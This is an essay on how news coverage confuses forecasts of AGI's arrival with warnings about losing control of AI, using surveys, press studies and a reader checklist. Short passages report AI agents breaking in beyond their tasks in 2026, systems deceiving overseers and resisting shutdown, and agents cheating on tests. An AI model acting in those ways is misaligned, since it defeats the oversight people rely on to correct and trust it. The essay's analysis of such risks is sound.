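A researcher who doubts that AGI is near but worries about losing control of AI is hard to fit into a news story. Felix Simon, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of a new technology usually splits into two extremes, apocalypse and utopia, before it becomes more balanced. A reporter looking for one voice on each side has little use for a third position and may assign the researcher to whichever side seems closer. Four mistaken inferences make this error easy, and researchers sometimes make them too.

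### "AGI is far off, so there is no danger"

On 20 September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Oren Etzioni under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His evidence was a poll that the AAAI had sent on his behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work in AI. Eighty replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the only question, which was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" and included Nick Bostrom's definition of the term.

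| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Because 92.5% of the answers fell into that range, he concluded that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell pointed out in a reply in the same magazine that nobody had asked the fellows whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

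Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about outcomes as well as timing. More than half of the 29 who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". More than half also thought it would take over 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. The two surveys agreed about timing, but only Bostrom's covered danger. His evidence was thin, because few researchers replied and "on balance bad" is much milder than extinction. Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic, but neither survey could show how many experts feared for humanity.

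In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he still described his own poll as data about risk and did not mention the missing question. He was less dismissive than his headline suggested, telling Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over the next 50 to 100 years or more. Russell also expected a long wait, so he and Etzioni disagreed largely about how early to start preparing.

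News coverage left out most of this. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, used the poll to report what experts thought of Bostrom's warnings, with a caption joking that Skynet is "not keen on those pesky humans".

### "They are worried, so they must expect AGI soon"

The Inverse article made the opposite mistake. It said that, "contrary to the megaphoned voices", the situation was neither urgent nor imminent, implying that the people raising the alarm had claimed otherwise. Yet its next sentence acknowledged that Bostrom's institute thinks long-term.

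Dafoe and Russell listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky as people who had pointed to the risks but, as far as the two knew, had never called superintelligence imminent. Minsky is a poor example because in 1970, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Some worried people have expected AGI soon, and some of them have been badly wrong, but their mistakes don't refute the others.

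A worry does imply something about timing if it comes with a deadline. When a catastrophe requires AGI,

$$P(\text{catastrophe by year } t) \;\leq\; P(\text{AGI by year } t).$$

Jacob Coxon, for instance, estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. If only AGI could cause it, he must give AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving in that time, but he could still think there is a 90% chance that it takes longer. Coxon also said that the companies were racing straight to superintelligence, so he probably expects it much sooner, but a journalist can't infer that from the 10% estimate. An extinction estimate with no deadline implies nothing about when AGI will arrive.

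### "They reject Skynet, so they reject the risk"

In September 2016, a panel of researchers for AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, reported that "Unlike in the movies, there is no race of superhuman robots" on the horizon, and that one was probably not even possible. Russell quotes the line in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* and is surprised that AI researchers would call such AI impossible. The panel's sentence both rejects a film plot and makes a forecast about superhuman machines. A reader who agrees that the plot is silly may accept the forecast without noticing it. The sentence doesn't address the possibility of a bodiless system that people can't switch off.

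Journalists could have made the same mistake ten years later, when Gary Marcus published a post titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans". The post warned of "many real risks", but someone who read only the title would have thought he dismissed them.

Yann LeCun rejects both the Skynet scenario and the wider worry about losing control of AI, but he has a separate argument against each, so a reporter has to ask him about both.

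People worried about AI risk sometimes encourage the confusion. Asterisk, a magazine that takes the risk seriously, jokes in *Why Worry?*, its introduction to the arguments, that critics had "quite reasonably" decided that "those of us worried about Skynet are all insane". In doing so, it accepts the critics' description of what the worry is about.

### A probability mistaken for a share of people

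The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse: the probability of disaster that researchers gave, and the share of researchers who gave at least a certain probability. Suppose ten researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 67%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16%, and 40% of the group gave at least a 10% chance. All three figures are correct, but it would be false to say that "5% of researchers expect extinction" or that "researchers see a 40% chance of extinction".

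Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers three questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answers were 5% that AI advances would cause this, 5% that they would do so within 100 years, and 10% that human inability to control AI would cause it. The means were much higher, at 16%, 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very large figures.

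When the survey results came out in January 2024, the headlines all gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by saying the survey had found a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the question about control had a median of 10%, so Gizmodo had combined the number from one question with the wording of another. Gizmodo also reported that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, but about half of them had given an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%.

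In the IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) called the 5% figure a mean, but the true mean was more than three times as high. Felton also quoted the shares of researchers who gave larger probabilities, so a careful reader could see that 5% was not a consensus.

The researchers also made a small error, which Felton repeated. In one passage of their preprint, they wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. That can't be right for the question about control, because the median answer was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51.4% had given more than 10%. The preprint's abstract has the correct wording, "at least a 10% chance".

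Even an accurate median does not show how much the experts disagree, so a headline that presents it as what "researchers think" implies an agreement that did not exist. According to a Slate Star Codex post about the 2016 edition of the survey, several experts thought strong AI was practically certain by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

Some researchers object to the survey as well as to the headlines. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or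 what it would be able to do by then. Margaret Mitchell, of Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

Van Erven's objection is the strongest, since two people who both answer "10%" may have quite different disasters in mind. Dietterich's objection affects the results less than it might seem, because only the question about long-run impact told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and that question had the lowest share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance. Mitchell's suspicion doesn't explain much either, because senior respondents gave similar answers. Katja Grace replied that it is worth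 knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but not of how newspapers reported the answers.

### Coverage of the 2026 break-ins

The Associated Press explainer of 14 September 2026 merges the question of whether AGI is near with the question of whether people could lose control of AI in one sentence, though it separates them in several others. After describing the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Veiga wrote that the break-ins seemed to reflect one of the biggest fears about AI, that "if models achieve artificial general intelligence" the models could cause an irreversible catastrophe or subjugate humanity. But none of the agents was AGI, so the break-ins were evidence of what can go wrong without it. A reader could take Veiga's sentence to mean that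 AGI had nearly arrived, or that there would be no danger until it did.

The rest of the explainer is more careful. Veiga defines a rogue agent as one that acts beyond the task it was given, which an agent of any ability can do. Veiga also separates timing from likelihood, reporting that there is no widely accepted estimate of how soon any of the scenarios might happen and no consensus on how likely they are.

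Two other passages in the explainer could mislead readers. One divides doomsday scenarios into two kinds, control by a superintelligence and misuse by criminals or rogue states, which leaves out gradual disempowerment. The other repeats the reassuring conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* without mentioning that the evidence for it predates the break-ins.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published five days earlier, discusses the dangers without using the term AGI. It distinguishes between people who use AI as a weapon, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Its risk estimates are harder to interpret because, printed together, they look like estimates of the same thing. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten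 years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% for extinction, and Axios mentions no deadline. Dario Amodei gave 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

The clearest statement in the article comes from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently. The statement is conditional and gives no date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could fully agree with it.

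### What studies of the press have found

These articles show that the mistakes happen, but not how often. The existing studies of AI coverage have mostly counted topics and tone.

The largest of these studies, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, and checked its work against samples they had labelled by hand. GPT-4o found harms in 12,385 articles. The leading categories were social, economic and environmental harms and malicious use. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category that includes loss of control, appeared in 20% of the American articles and 21% of the Israeli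 ones, and less often elsewhere.

That category also covers ordinary incompetence, so the share of articles about losing control must be smaller still. Allaham and colleagues found that American outlets divided the subject along political lines. Left-leaning outlets wrote about what AI does badly, such as guardrails that users can easily break, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and losing control over civilisation. A reader of only one kind of outlet would seldom see Marcus's view, in which AI is dangerous partly *because* it works badly. (The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, so it may not represent the most prestigious newspapers.)

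*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published in the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Until recently, journalists at these newspapers, at least, had little occasion to merge the two views.

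Vicsek and colleagues also found that an article's tone depended heavily on whom the reporter interviewed. When everyone quoted had a stake in the product, 71% of articles mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% when no one quoted had a stake. A reporter who relies on the same company for both a date for AGI and an estimate of the danger is likely to present the two as a single story.

Other research suggests that the press does more than spread hype. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The study found more doubt and tension in the coverage than critics of the press had assumed, but also a recurring suggestion that AI's advance is inevitable, which treats the question of timing as settled without any argument. Kim and Jung (2025) found that news media amplified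 the risks of AI but had limited influence on public discussion. None of these researchers counted how often journalists infer an expert's opinion of the danger from the expert's timeline, or the reverse. They could do so fairly easily by comparing articles with the full interviews or surveys behind them.

### Robots in stories and pictures

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal published a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of using AI to dominate others, for example, goes with the fear that it will rise up against its makers. The same year, they and Kate Coughlan published a survey of 1,078 people in Britain, a quarter of whom thought that AI meant robots. Someone who pictures robots will find it hard to see a message board full of agents cheating on a test as a loss of control.

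Pictures make this worse. A photograph of a Terminator above an article about reward hacking gives readers the impression that the worry is about killer robots. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers free alternatives to the usual stock photographs of white humanoid robots and glowing brains. Its 2023 guide, by Dihal and Tania Duarte, advises editors to avoid references to science fiction.

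The articles are less fanciful than the pictures. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, published between 2022 and 2024, for language that credits AI systems with humanlike thought. Such language was present but not dominant, and its use varied more between outlets than between regions. The articles used it for several purposes, including to criticize AI companies' claims.

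### Why the mistakes keep happening

News coverage merges the two views partly because its vocabulary is imprecise. Nieman Lab's *"AI" discourse as misinformation* argues that journalists who write only "AI" conflate AGI with the generative AI that people already use. "AI could escape human control" and "AI can't be trusted with a train timetable" then sound like contradictory claims about one machine. An April 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times observed that executives and columnists often "flirt with the term AGI" and then switch to something vaguer. OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement that defined AGI by whether AI could generate $100 billion in profits. A forecast of AGI in that sense predicts profits and has no bearing on whether anyone can control the product.

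Researchers have also combined the two claims in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter said that "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. Marcus signed it, although he thought current systems had little to do with AGI, so a reporter who took the signatures as support for every sentence would have misunderstood him. The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May was harder to misread because it made no claim about how capable AI was.

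For years many researchers said nothing about the risks of advanced AI. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* article, a researcher with ten years in the field recalled assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry, but came to believe the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. After several rounds of hype had ended in failure, most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks. Reporters who wanted an expert on the subject therefore had to draw on a small and unusually worried group.

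The academic literature is not always a better guide than news coverage. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the assumptions behind research on existential risk from AI, covering 81 peer-reviewed papers. In its summary of the review, Human-IST mentions "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and descriptions of AI as if it were human. Researchers also use numbers in ways that outsiders can't be expected to follow. Axios notes that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, so most people who saw his figure were outsiders.

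Other critics think the confusion benefits AI companies. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that hype about AGI and fear of extinction reinforce each other. Promises of AGI attract investment and make the technology seem inevitable. Warnings of extinction strengthen those promises by portraying flawed systems as all-powerful and encouraging a race with China. The institute calls these ideas "twin myths" that distract from evidence of AI's limits.

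Some of this is persuasive, because a warning that a product might overpower humanity also advertises the product. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's warning as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But a company's motive for publicising a danger is weak evidence about whether the danger exists. Coxon was leaving the company, and many of the academics who say similar things have nothing to sell.

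The institute also makes a version of the first mistake. It cites the AAAI survey, in which 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough to achieve AGI, as evidence against the promise of AGI. It then treats fear of extinction as the other half of the same myth. But most respondents considered an acceptable level of risk a higher priority than pursuing AGI, so they still cared about its dangers despite their doubts. The institute also argues that AI can only remix what people have already made, a claim that has become harder to defend.

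Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously* makes the opposite complaint, that most journalists respond to the idea of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" because they think executives invented it as a marketing stunt. If so, the scepticism that protects readers from company publicity can also lead reporters to dismiss the question of control.

### Questions to ask about an article

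A reader can catch most of these mistakes without any technical knowledge, by asking a few questions:

- What does the article mean by AGI? If it doesn't say, a date for AGI tells the reader very little.
- Did anybody ask the experts about danger, or only about dates? Etzioni's poll asked only about dates.
- Is a percentage the chance of an event or a share of people? If it is a chance, is it a median or a mean, and how widely did the answers vary?
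- What is the bad outcome, and by when? Extinction within ten years, extinction at any time and things going "really, really badly" need separate numbers.
- Is the warning conditional? "If we build it, we will lose control" is not a prediction that anyone will build it soon.
- When an expert calls a scenario science fiction, which part is the expert rejecting? It may be the robots, the speed, the date or the whole idea of losing control.
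- If a company announces that it has built AGI, what can its system do that it couldn't do before? AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that such an announcement, on whatever definition, gives nobody a reason to act.
- Would the expert still be worried if AGI were 30 years further off? Russell would be. Amodei's warning that agents might seize the internet within a year would lose most of its force.
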